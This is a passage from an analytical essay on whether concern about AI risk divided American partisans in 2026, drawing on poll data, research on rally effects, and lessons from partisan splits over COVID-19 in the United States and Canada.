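| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Same question | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 88% | 59% | 29 |
| Oppose an AI data center in their community | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 78% | 56% | 22 |

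The 24-point gap in late September is close to the 21-point gap that Quinnipiac measured in March. This comparison is weak evidence because the questions differ, but it suggests that the public did not split over the summer.

### How the gap varies by question

Much of the party gap on a given question seems to come from the subject that the question links to AI. In the Annenberg surveys, Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the environment, long a partisan subject, but only 9 points more likely to expect it to harm privacy or children's safety online. In each party, 57% expected AI to help medical research. The widest gap in Quinnipiac's March poll was on letting the military use AI to select targets, which 72% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans opposed. People were probably drawing on their existing views of the environment or the military, and would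 have answered similarly about many other technologies.

Questions about regulation have a related problem when they ask people to rate the government. Trump was president by 2026, so a Democrat who said the government was doing too little on AI may partly have been expressing a view of him. Democrats and Republicans can largely agree on AI policy and still disagree about the president. The clearest example is *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on September 15–16. In it, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans said they cared more about safety than innovation in AI, a gap of 7 points, but 86% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy, a gap of 68 points.

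Only 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 42% were unsure, though 77% approved of the job he was doing as president. The poll began the day after Trump called the danger of AI a hoax, so his supporters had little time to adopt that position and may not have done so.

Specific safety rules were so popular that the share opposed cannot have differed much between the parties. A later survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. If about three in ten adults are Republicans, at most about 30% of Republicans were opposed, even if every opponent was a Republican. The question did not mention Trump, a party, the price of the standards or which level of government would enforce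 them. A question that mentioned federal preemption would probably divide people more, although in Annenberg's first round, earlier in the year, only 15% of each party wanted state governments to take the lead on regulating AI. The federal government was the choice of 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans, and the rest were unsure.

In the Politico poll, Trump and Harris voters differed more on whether to pause AI development (a 14-point gap) than on whether there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (10 points). Still, more Trump voters wanted a pause (44%) than wanted to continue building powerful AI for its benefits (40%). Among Harris voters, the split was 58% to 28%.

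Concern about competition with China accounts for some of this difference. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that the public was split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind, and that Trump voters in particular valued staying ahead of other countries. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to say that competing with China was highly important, but most people in both parties agreed that the government should keep AI under human control. A Republican who opposes a pause may therefore agree that AI is dangerous but think losing to China would be worse, and might support a pause that also bound China.

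Opposition to data centers is a poor measure of belief in AI risk, because people can object to a nearby data center's local, visible effects without worrying about rogue AI agents. Among opponents in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason and 64% gave water use.

### Liberals and conservatives since 2023

The longest comparison that covers the crisis comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were.

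The party-gap formula works for ideology too, with liberals in place of Democrats and conservatives in place of Republicans:

G in 2023 = 42 − 45 = −3

G in 2026 = 61 − 44 = +17

ΔG = (61 − 42) − (44 − 45) = 19 + 1 = 20

Conservatives were initially 3 points more worried about AI risk than liberals, but liberals ended up 17 points more worried than conservatives. Liberals' growing concern accounts for 19 points of this 20-point shift, while conservatives' concern barely changed. Issue polarization, the increase in the gap's absolute size, was 14 points.

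A senator from a conservative state can therefore still find a large minority of conservative voters who share the worry, which makes a bipartisan law more likely.

Many Democrats call themselves moderates, and if they are less worried than liberals, the gap between the parties will be smaller than the gap between liberals and conservatives. Some of the rise could also come from moderates who already worried about AI starting to call themselves liberals.

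The measurements are also three years apart, so the increase among liberals could have come after Trump returned to office, after his alliance with technology executives, after the breach or at any other point in between. Conservatives might have grown more worried during the summer and then calmed down, and the two measurements would not show it.

### What the timing shows about cause

To find out whether the crisis divided the parties, researchers would need to ask identical questions shortly before and after it. Only a few poll comparisons come close to this, and none isolates the effect of the breach, the September warnings or Trump's reply.

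In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 53% in the poll released on September 30, hardly changed after an alarming summer. The parties could still have moved apart, because opposite shifts can cancel out in the national figure. If the parties were the same size, a 6-point rise among Democrats and a 6-point fall among Republicans would leave the total unchanged but widen the gap between them from 7 points in March to 19. The question may also be poorly suited to detecting alarm about rogue agents, because people can think AI threatens humanity and still find it useful at work. In the September poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

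Better evidence about Republicans comes from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that has repeatedly asked whether people view AI favorably. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) shows that AI's net rating among Republicans (the favorable share minus the unfavorable share) fell from +17 in December 2025 to −1 in September 2026, then rose back to +15 on October 1–5.

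Trump's cue to his party could explain this pattern. Republicans would have heard the warnings, then heard their president call the warnings a hoax, and regained their good opinion of AI. Trump had also held a summit with technology executives, where he argued that the companies should regulate themselves. The scare may also have worn off because nothing terrible happened in the following weeks.

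Comparing Republicans with everyone else helps to separate these explanations. A party cue should mainly change opinion among Trump's supporters, while fading alarm should change it in both parties. Among all Americans, the net rating rose by 10 points, from −9 to +1. If Republicans made up about 40% of the sample, their 16-point increase would account for about 6 of those points, and everyone else's rating must have risen by 6 or 7 points on average. So opinion seems to have recovered generally, but more among Republicans, and Trump may be the reason for the difference.

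The extra part is uncertain. With 400 Republicans in each survey, chance could move their net rating by about 13 points between surveys (at the 95% level), so even the 16-point increase is only just outside that range. The drop before it is also hard to date, because it could have come at any time in the nine months after December, including before the breach. Liking AI is also different from thinking it safe, and some people presumably went back to liking their chatbots without changing their minds about frontier AI.

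As a rough comparison, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* shows that worry had also been growing in Britain at the time of the September warnings, so concern about AI can rise without an American party promoting it. To learn whether Trump's posts mattered, one would have to compare changes in worry among British left-wing and right-wing voters with those among Democrats and Republicans. If the right became less worried only in the United States, Trump would be a likelier cause than anything conservatives have in common across countries.

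The evidence so far fits a partisan gap that had mostly opened before the breach, largely because Democrats became more worried, and that Trump may have widened slightly in September. The Annenberg panel could test this properly because its members gave their views on regulation and on AI's likely effect on the country in the weeks up to July 19. Their answers to the same questions after September would show who had changed their mind.

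## Why a shock first produces agreement, and how the agreement fades

After some national shocks, support for the president rises quickly in both parties and then fades over weeks or months. This rally effect is agreement about a leader rather than about a danger, although people who trust the president in a crisis are presumably more willing to accept the president's account of it.

### Which events produce a rally

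The political scientist John Mueller first carefully defined the rally effect in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970). A rally event had to be international, involve the United States and its president directly, and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". Mueller later found that the public reacted to good and bad events in about the same way. His triggers included startling technology, such as Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957.

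Gallup (2001) listed the 16 events since 1941 after which a president's approval rose by 10 points or more. Fourteen concerned foreign affairs, including Pearl Harbor (12 points) and the seizure of American hostages in Iran in 1979 (13 points). The other two were Bill Clinton's sex scandal and impeachment. No industrial accident made the list, although the period included the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

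Rallies are less dependable than a list of the biggest ones suggests. *Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?* (Baker and Oneal, 2001) examined all 193 US military disputes with other countries between 1933 and 1992. The average rally after a use of force was too small to distinguish from chance. According to a review of the research, *The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force* (Murray, 2017), only full-scale wars, about 2% of the cases, reliably produced large rallies. Outside the United States, disputes may even make leaders less popular. That was the average effect in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2024), which used 34,118 survey responses to estimate the effects of 46 disputes on leaders in 27 countries.

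Even a war does not always unite the public. President Trump's average approval was 41% just before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026 and 39% by the ceasefire in April, as Ramsay and Gallagher (2026) report in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*. Support for the war never reached a majority in the polls they reviewed.

### Patriotism or silence

One explanation for rallies is patriotism. A threat from outside makes people think of themselves as Americans first and as Democrats or Republicans second, and the president is the obvious person to rally around. Hetherington and Nelson (2003), in *Anatomy of a Rally Effect*, add that an American president is both head of state and head of government, roles that Britain divides between the monarch and the prime minister. In a crisis people respond to the president as a symbol of the nation, but later they go back to judging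 the president as a politician.

Richard Brody, another political scientist, thought the cause of a rally was a lack of criticism. When a crisis breaks, the White House has nearly all the information, so opposition politicians keep quiet or offer vague support. Reporters mostly cover disagreements among officials, and for a while they have none to cover. In Brody's account, voters who normally hear their own party attack the president take its silence as a cue that the president must be doing well.

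Brody's best evidence that rallies are not a patriotic reflex is that only one of two ship seizures set one off. President Johnson got no rally after North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo* in 1968, but President Ford's approval rose 11 points after Cambodia seized the *Mayaguez* in 1975. Hetherington and Nelson reply that Ford sent in the Marines while Johnson let North Korea keep the *Pueblo*, so only Ford gave patriots a reason to rally.

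They also suspect that Brody has cause and effect backwards, because politicians may hold back criticism when they see the public rallying. The day after the hostage seizure in 1979, the Republican presidential candidate John Connally criticized President Carter. The public reacted so badly that Connally reversed course and called on the country to support the president.

The 2001 rally gives some further support to the patriotism explanation. *Rally Effect of 9/11 Terrorist Attacks Virtually Gone* (Moore, 2002) reports that approval of Congress also doubled, from 42% to 84%. Brody's account concerns criticism of the president, so it doesn't readily explain why approval of Congress rose. The blog The Monkey Cage (2008) describes an analysis by the political scientist Jonathan Ladd of a survey that questioned the same people in 2000 and 2002. Bush's ratings rose most among those who paid little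 attention to politics, whatever they thought about defense. These people were the least likely to have noticed what Democratic leaders were or weren't saying. Ladd's result is only suggestive, since attentive people also have firmer opinions and would move less for that reason alone.

The evidence on ordinary crises favors Brody's side. In the 193 disputes they studied, Baker and Oneal found rallies more likely when the White House spoke publicly about the event and when both parties supported the administration's policy. Baum and Groeling (2008), in *Crossing the Water's Edge*, argue that what voters hear in news coverage of a debate often differs from what politicians are saying, and that the coverage may matter more than the debate itself.

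Hetherington and Nelson conclude that patriotism explains how a rally starts and the behavior of opposition leaders explains how long it lasts. That seems right for attacks on the scale of September 11. Smaller events may produce little patriotic feeling, and in that case the opposition's reaction could decide whether a rally appears at all.

### President Bush after September 11

On September 7–10, 2001, 51% of Americans approved of how George W. Bush was doing his job. By September 15 the figure was 86%, and a week later it was 90%, the highest Gallup had ever recorded for a president.

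Most of the new support came from people who had not voted for Bush. The table uses Hetherington and Nelson's figures and a November 2001 Gallup poll. The party gap is negative because Bush was a Republican.

| Date | Democrats approving | Republicans approving | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2001 | 28% | 89% | −61 |
| September 21, 2001 | 84% | 98% | −14 |
| November 2–4, 2001 | 78% | 99% | −21 |
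| Early October 2002 | 45% | 95% | −50 |

Republican approval could hardly rise, because nearly all Republicans approved already. This pattern is typical. In *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon*, Baum studied major American uses of force from 1953 to 1998. Under Republican presidents, approval rose by about 8% of its previous level among Democrats, 4% among independents and 2.5% among Republicans. A rally therefore narrows the party gap mainly by adding temporary support from the other party, and the gap reopens as that support fades.

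Bush's approval fell slowly in this case. It stayed within five points of its peak for 16 weeks, whereas earlier presidents had typically lost that much in one to four weeks, according to Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak* (2002). It then fell steadily, to 66% by September 2002. Pew Research Center (2002) traced that year's decline mainly to Democrats, whose approval went from nearly seven in ten in January to four in ten by September. Democratic leaders had spent the year attacking Bush over energy, corporate scandals and the economy, while most of them still supported the war on terrorism. Bush's approval returned to its early September 2001 level only in October 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Falls to Pre-9/11 Approval Rating* (2003), and by then the invasion of Iraq had produced another rally, of 13 points.

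### A simple model of the decline

A standard way to describe something that fades is exponential decay:

S(t) = S0 + R·e^(−λt)

Here S(t) is support t months after the peak, S0 is the level before the shock, R is the size of the initial rise (not the Republican share, as it was earlier) and λ is the rate of decay. For Bush, S0 was 51 and R was 39. After 12 months support was 66, so 15 of the 39 points remained:

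λ = ln(39/15) / 12 ≈ 0.080 per month

half-life = ln 2 / λ ≈ 8.7 months

The rally lost half its size roughly every nine months, assuming Bush's approval before the rally was 51%. That starting level was low, since his approval had been 55% to 57% in August, according to Gallup (2001). Starting from 56% shortens the half-life to 6.8 months.

The exponential curve also has the wrong shape. It puts Bush's approval at about 75% after six months, when it had actually only just dropped to 80%. A straight line that loses six points every three months fits better. Exponential decay is fastest at the start, but Bush's losses came later, as one would expect if the rally held until the opposition began to criticize him.

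The same calculation for each party, using the August and October figures in the table, gives a half-life of about 7 months among Democrats and 21 among Republicans. The Republican figure is very rough, because it rests on a rise of only 9 points. The party gap after t months is then

G(t) = (28 + 56·e^(−0.095t)) − (89 + 9·e^(−0.032t))

which is −14 at the peak, −37 after six months and −49 after a year. Most of this widening would have happened even if both parties had cooled at the same rate, simply because Democrats had gained so much more support that they could lose.

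If concern fades faster in one party than in the other, a temporary gap opens between them. In a hypothetical example, an AI incident raises concern from 50% to 70% in both parties, and the increase has a half-life of 12 months among Democrats and 4 months among Republicans. After four months, concern is at 66% among Democrats and 60% among Republicans. The gap peaks at nearly 8 points in the tenth month, then closes as both parties return to 50%.

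A party gap that opens after a scare may therefore be temporary and show only that one side calmed down sooner. For the gap to last, the level of concern to which a party's supporters return has to change. A party cue could change it by giving them a lasting reason to take the danger more or less seriously than before. Researchers can't tell from polls taken in the first few months whether a gap is temporary or lasting.

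### Trump, the governors and foreign leaders in March 2020

COVID-19 was a far deadlier shock than September 11, but Trump's rally in approval was small. His approval rose from 44% to 49% during March 2020, according to Gallup (2020), and it had already reached 49% in January. Gallup found that it fell to 43% in April, with only 7% of Democrats approving. By late April it was at 49% again. A five-point rise that comes and goes like this is hard to distinguish from normal movement in the polls.

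The public was willing to rally behind other leaders. In a March poll by Monmouth University, 72% of Americans said their state's governor was handling the outbreak well, including 76% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans, a gap of 3 points. Only 19% of Democrats said the same of Trump, compared with 89% of Republicans, a gap of 70 points in the other direction. The poll didn't measure how much the governors' ratings had risen, but they could hardly have rated so well in both parties without winning over many people who had voted against them.

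Leaders abroad also gained support. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* cites research showing that trust in government rose in New Zealand during the first 18 days of its lockdown, and that more people in several European countries intended to vote for the governing party. The researchers who found the European increase thought people had simply judged the lockdowns to be good policy.

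One likely reason Trump gained so little is that few Democrats were open to persuasion. In an experiment described in *Did the COVID-19 pandemic help or hurt Donald Trump's political fortunes?*, reminding Democrats of the pandemic either left their support for Trump unchanged or lowered it. Trump's handling of the outbreak and the Democrats' criticism of it may also have limited his gain. The nature of the threat can't explain the small gain, since the virus was the same everywhere. The parties soon divided over the disease itself.

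### How long attention lasts

Agreement can also fade because people stop thinking about the danger. The economist Anthony Downs described this in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) as the issue-attention cycle, which has five stages:

1. The problem exists, and may be serious, but only experts and interest groups care.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved quickly.
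3. People learn what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or feel threatened by the subject, and another issue takes its place.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though any agencies and laws created during the alarm usually survive.

Downs thought an issue was most likely to go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority, came from arrangements that benefited many people, and was not exciting enough to hold an audience. AI in 2026 fits the first two conditions fairly well but fits the third badly, because AI companies keep releasing new models and people find the subject fascinating. Concern about AI might therefore fade more slowly, or return more often, than concern about, say, water pollution.

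Some evidence suggests that rallies fade because public attention shifts. Hetherington and Nelson report that an ABC News poll in January 2002 asked about trust in government in two ways. 69% of people trusted the government to do right most of the time when the question mentioned national security and the war on terrorism, but only 38% did when it mentioned the economy, health care and education. So four months after the attacks, people still trusted the government on terrorism, and general trust was falling because they were thinking about other subjects again. Ostrom, Kraitzman and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern over Bush's whole presidency, with the economy, terrorism and Iraq each strongly affecting approval while it was prominent.

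The durations in Gallup's list give a rough idea of how long a shock's effect lasts. The 15 rallies before 2001 lasted between 5 and 41 weeks, with a median of 16. None of the first bills on the Hugging Face breach had passed by November 12, 16 weeks after they appeared. But approval of a president is only a loose guide to interest in a danger, and the alarm about AI may have been briefer. Republicans' opinion of AI was much worse in September than the previous December, but had nearly recovered by early October.

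### Would an AI incident produce a rally?

An AI crisis would probably not produce a rally if a domestic company caused it and there was no foreign attacker. This is an inference from other kinds of crisis, since the research on rallies covers wars, diplomacy, terrorism and disease.

The breach met Mueller's test of being specific and dramatic, but it was not an international confrontation and did not directly involve the president. The agents belonged to an American company, so there was no outside enemy to unite against. After a domestic failure, people tend to ask who let it happen, and they may blame the government. Some of the scholars reviewed in *The early COVID-19 pandemic and democratic attitudes* think voters punish leaders for almost any misfortune, even shark attacks. Others think voters judge the response, and *How COVID-19 affects voting for incumbents* cites evidence that politicians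 who handle natural disasters well gain support.

The governors' ratings in 2020 are the best reason to doubt this inference. They show that people of both parties can unite behind a leader without a human enemy if the danger affects everyone and the leader is visibly dealing with it. An AI incident that shut down hospitals or the power grid might have the same effect. The breach affected few people, and in September Trump denied there was a danger, so the public had no presidential response to support.

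An attack on the United States by a foreign government using AI agents would be much more like the events on Gallup's list. A sudden Chinese lead in AI might be too, since it would resemble Sputnik. But a rally of that kind could work against caution, because Americans would be uniting behind the president to beat a rival, and many might want AI development to go faster.

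## How party leaders divided the public over COVID-19

American party leaders disagreed about COVID-19 from the first weeks of 2020, and by late March their supporters were behaving differently from each other. Canadian party leaders agreed about the disease, and Canadian voters mostly did too. Both outcomes fit a theory of public opinion from the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992).

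### Zaller's model

Most people cannot judge for themselves how dangerous a new virus is, so they rely on messages from politicians, officials and experts. In Zaller's model, a message changes a person's mind only if the person both receives it and accepts it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at recognizing which side a message comes from, so they more often reject what the other party says. People who pay little attention miss most of the debate, and they sometimes accept an argument from the other party because they don't realize whose it is.

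A simplified version of the model shows what follows from this. Let r be the chance that people hear what their own party's leaders say about a disease, a the chance that they accept it once they have heard it, and b the share who thought the disease was dangerous beforehand. Everyone ignores the other party's leaders. The share who end up thinking the disease is dangerous is then

C = r·a·m + (1 − r·a)·b

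where m is 1 if their own leaders call the disease dangerous and 0 if their leaders call the danger exaggerated. Suppose that b is 50% in both parties, a is 80%, and r is 90% for people who pay close attention and 20% for people who pay little.

| What leaders say | Voters' attention | Democrats worried | Republicans worried | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties' leaders call the disease dangerous | High | 86% | 86% | 0 |
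| Both parties' leaders call the disease dangerous | Low | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Democratic leaders call it dangerous, Republican leaders call it exaggerated | High | 86% | 14% | 72 |
| Democratic leaders call it dangerous, Republican leaders call it exaggerated | Low | 58% | 42% | 16 |

When leaders agree, attentive people in both parties arrive at the same view and everyone else lags behind, but attentive people end up furthest apart when leaders disagree. This may partly explain why the Cultural Cognition Project found the widest disagreement over climate change among the most scientifically literate people, who probably follow the news more closely than most.

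A crisis makes almost everyone pay more attention to the news. Pickup, Stecula and van der Linden (2020), in *Novel Coronavirus, Old Partisanship*, cite polling in which 89% of Americans said they were following news of the virus closely in March 2020. If leaders take opposite sides then, most of the country is paying enough attention to divide along with them. Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020), in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, likewise draw on Zaller to say that the public usually polarizes on prominent issues unless political leaders agree.

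### What American leaders said

In January 2020 the Trump administration compared the virus to seasonal flu and said it was under control. Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020), in *Elusive consensus*, measured how differently the parties in Congress talked about the pandemic by testing how well a computer could guess a member's party from the text of a tweet about it. Democrats emphasized public health, while Republicans emphasized China and the effects on business.

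The parties' messages did overlap. The Pew Research Center found that 22% of tweets about the virus by members of Congress used terms such as "hand-washing" or "social distancing", and that nearly every member of each party posted at least one such tweet. But Pew's researchers also read a sample of more than 10,000 tweets by hand, and fewer than one in 1,000 from Republicans directly criticized the administration, while fewer than one in 200 from Democrats praised it. Republican voters could hear sensible health advice from their representatives, but almost never heard them contradict the president.

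### How people behaved

*Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) reports a survey of 3,000 American adults taken on March 20–23, 2020, a week after Trump declared a national emergency. The survey covered 38 behaviors, worries and policy views. The table shows the party gap on seven behaviors, adjusted for age, race, income, education, state and other characteristics. The last column shows the corresponding gap between people with family incomes of $150,000 and $50,000.

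| Behavior | All adults | Party gap | Income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for information about COVID-19 | 55% | 19 | 0 |
| Avoided contact with others | 66% | 17 | 8 |
| Avoided gatherings | 77% | 12 | 1 |
| Quarantined themselves | 36% | 12 | 2 |
| Washed hands more often | 85% | 9 | 5 |
| Bought hand sanitizer | 41% | 8 | 6 |
| Changed travel plans | 33% | 6 | 15 |

Income clearly mattered only for travel, presumably because richer people had more trips to cancel. Gadarian and colleagues also used a statistical procedure to select the most useful predictors of each of the 38 answers from 87 candidates. It selected being a Democrat 31 times and the next most frequent predictor, having only a high school education, 17 times.

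Survey answers about behavior are unreliable when the behavior has become political, because Democrats may exaggerate their caution and Republicans may play theirs down. Phone records avoid this problem. In *Polarization and public health*, Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) used location data from about 45 million mobile devices to count visits to shops, restaurants, hospitals and other public places between late January and mid-July, and compared counties by Trump's share of the 2016 vote. In the week of April 6, when Americans were going out least, a county where Trump had won 81% of the vote had 11.5% more visits than an otherwise similar county where he had won 41%. In the week of May 11, the difference was 15.2%. Allcott and colleagues found no such difference in 2019 using the same adjustments.

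These percentages make the division sound larger than it was. By early April, visits had fallen 64% nationwide from their January level. An 11.5% difference in the remaining visits is about 4% of January's visits, a small fraction of the total drop. People in strongly Republican counties also stayed home, though somewhat less.

Democrats and Republicans also disagreed about the danger. In a survey of 2,000 adults in early April, Allcott and colleagues found that strong Democrats put the chance of catching the virus within a month, without any distancing, at 60.5%, while strong Republicans put it at 49.6%. Strong Democrats expected about 231,000 new cases in April and strong Republicans about 174,000. Some of this gap could have been the partisan cheering that Fiorina suspects in many survey answers. To check, the researchers randomly offered half the respondents a chance at up to $100 for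 an accurate forecast, and the gap did not shrink. The incentive was modest, because only ten people would be paid, but it did narrow the gap on an openly political question. The difference in forecasts therefore probably reflected what people believed.

Such differences have a cost even if the total amount of distancing stays the same, because a given amount costs least when people who face similar risks and costs share it evenly. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the country lost about $2.7 billion a year, or $8.24 per person, because Democrats did more than their share and Republicans did less.

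In *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern between March and May, with the gap between Republican and Democratic counties growing as the pandemic went on. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University advised caution about the results because partisanship and distancing are both hard to measure. But the gap seems to have lasted. In *A tale of two pandemics*, Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023) combined phone data with 13,334 survey responses and found no sign by mid-February 2021 that the parties were converging, even among people at high risk of dying from the disease.

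### Messages from governors

Most Americans in both parties approved of how their own governor was handling the outbreak in March 2020, but governors persuaded Democrats more than Republicans to stay home. *Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors' recommendations for COVID-19 prevention* (Grossman, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared the dates when governors advised staying home on Twitter with phone movements in 3,100 counties. The advice reduced movement about as much as the legal orders that came later, but it had a larger effect in Democratic-leaning counties.

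The largest effects in those Democratic counties came from Republican governors, which is odd if people simply discount the other party. Democrats may have taken a Republican governor's call to stay home as a sign that the danger was real because it broke with the president's early position. Democratic counties in Republican states may also have received fewer warnings before then, and so had more behavior left to change.

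Other evidence suggests the usual partisan pattern, in which people discount what the other party's leaders say. *Political polarization, social fragmentation, and cooperation during a pandemic* (Cornelson and Miloucheva, 2020) found that people complied less with distancing rules when their governor belonged to the party they opposed, especially in states where that party's advocates were more hostile. This finding and the earlier one could both be right if most of the resistance came from Republicans with Democratic governors.

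### Deaths before and after vaccines

The early differences in behavior did not lead to a clear difference in deaths between the parties' voters, at least in the two states where researchers could link deaths to voting records. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter files from 2017. They used the pre-pandemic years to estimate how many people of each party, age group and county would normally have died each week. The excess death rate is the percentage by which actual deaths exceeded this estimate.

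Wallace and colleagues found that between March 2020 and March 2021, deaths were 19.4% above normal among Republicans and 18.8% among Democrats. After adjustment for age and state, the Republican rate was 0.9 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Vaccines became available to all adults in both states studied in April 2021. From then until December, deaths were 25.8% above normal among Republicans and 18.1% among Democrats, and the adjusted Republican rate was 7.7 points higher (with a 95% range of 6.0 to 9.3).

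One likely reason for the change is that distancing protects other people as well as the person who does it, while a vaccine mainly protects the person who takes it. Democrats who stayed home made their Republican neighbors less likely to be infected, and Republicans who went out put Democrats at risk, so the deaths were spread across both parties.

Wallace and colleagues didn't know who in their data had been vaccinated. They inferred that vaccines played a role because the gap was largest in counties with low vaccination rates and nearly disappeared in those with the highest. They also lacked causes of death and could not adjust for income, health insurance or existing illness. These omissions may matter, because *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* reports that ideology was already becoming a better predictor of Americans' health in the 2010s. The size of the gap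 is also uncertain. An earlier draft by the same researchers, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, estimated it at 10.4 points after vaccines became available.

Nearly all of the difference came from Ohio. Part of the reason may be that the researchers identified partisans differently in the two states. Florida voters register with a party, but in Ohio the researchers counted people as Republicans or Democrats only if they had recently voted in that party's primary. Primary voters tend to follow politics closely, and in Zaller's model divided leaders push such people furthest apart. This is speculation, though, and the two states differed in many other ways.

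*The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*, a nationwide study, found that death rates diverged earlier. Between October 2020 and February 2021, before most people could get a vaccine, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties. But county data don't identify the party of the people who died, and many of those who died in Republican counties were Democrats. Wallace and colleagues' data are better for determining whether Republicans themselves were more likely to die.

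Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, also dismissed the danger. *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found higher peaks of excess deaths in municipalities where more people had voted for him.

### Canada, where leaders agreed

In Canada, Merkley and colleagues collected 33,142 tweets that members of the federal parliament posted in early 2020 and read all 1,260 that mentioned COVID-19. Members of the three main parties recommended distancing and hygiene about equally often, and no member of any party tweeted that concern about the virus was exaggerated.

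Canadian voters agreed as well. In a survey of 2,499 citizens in early April, supporters of the Liberals, Conservatives and New Democrats did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the disease was or how much they practised social distancing, once the researchers had adjusted for ideology and demographics. People in Conservative-voting municipalities also searched Google for information on the coronavirus as often as people elsewhere, after similar adjustments.

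Adjusting for ideology slightly overstates the agreement, because Conservative voters are mostly on the right and ideology did make some difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most consistently left-wing Canadians rated the seriousness of the pandemic at 0.87 and the most consistently right-wing rated it at 0.71, so even the right-wing group thought it was serious. Merkley and colleagues warned that the agreement might not last as the economic costs grew.

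The best evidence that the virus itself did not divide people comes from Canada, where it arrived at about the same time as in the United States and required the same kinds of sacrifices. Canada is weaker evidence that leaders made the difference, because the two countries also differ in their health systems, their media and how much partisans dislike each other. Any of these could have helped Canada avoid a partisan divide.

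### Other explanations

The greater danger Democrats faced explains only part of why they were more careful than Republicans. Democrats are more likely to live in dense cities, which the virus reached first. When Allcott and colleagues adjusted for population density, local cases, deaths and other local conditions, the party gap in phone data shrank noticeably but remained substantial. Gadarian and colleagues found that local cases and deaths did not predict any of their 38 measures, and that adjusting for local rules did not remove the party differences.

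The path of the epidemic also counts against this explanation. Between May and September 2020, Republican counties with large Hispanic and Black populations were hit hardest, and Republican-leaning counties had the worst death rates that winter. If people had been responding only to local danger, the gap in caution should have closed or reversed, but Fan and colleagues found that it persisted.

Financial losses from staying home can't easily explain all of the partisan gap. Republicans may have had more to lose, since fewer of them may have had jobs they could do from a laptop, and small business owners stood to lose their livelihoods. Allcott and colleagues adjusted for occupation, income and education, but these are imperfect measures of such losses. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of 6,383 adults, found that party predicted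 how threatened people felt and whether they supported restrictions more strongly than losing a job or wages did. Money also can't easily explain the 9-point gap on handwashing, which costs almost nothing.

A lasting Republican distrust of public health officials, or of government restrictions generally, probably does not explain the early divide between the parties. In March 2020 Republicans were more willing than Democrats to restrict international travel, so they did not object to restrictions as such. Gadarian and colleagues also point out that Republicans were the more worried party during the Ebola outbreak of 2014, when Barack Obama was president. Distrust may well have mattered later, when the government was asking people to take a vaccine.

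The Ebola example suggests that people may also worry less when their own party holds the presidency, whatever the president says. If that were the main cause of the divide over COVID-19, Republicans should have become the more cautious party after Joe Biden took office in January 2021, but death rates later that year suggest they did not. And in Canada, supporters of the opposition Conservatives were about as worried as supporters of the governing Liberals.

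It is harder to rule out that Republican leaders were following their voters. A politician who hears from constituents that the lockdowns are ruining them has a reason to play down the virus, and surveys taken at a single moment cannot show whether leaders or voters changed their views first. Gadarian and colleagues say that their data do not identify a cause. Several studies that Allcott and colleagues cite provide some better evidence that messages matter. They found that people distanced less when they had, more or less by chance, seen news that played down the danger. Leaders and voters probably reinforced each other, but the leaders' message came before most Americans had any experience of the disease.

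### How far the comparison carries to AI

An experiment could directly test whether party leaders can divide the public over AI by showing everyone the same statement about AI risk and randomly attributing it to Trump, a leading Democrat, or nobody. Researchers do not seem to have published such an experiment yet. Pink and colleagues did something similar for COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 and found that endorsements from Republican leaders made Republicans more willing to be vaccinated.

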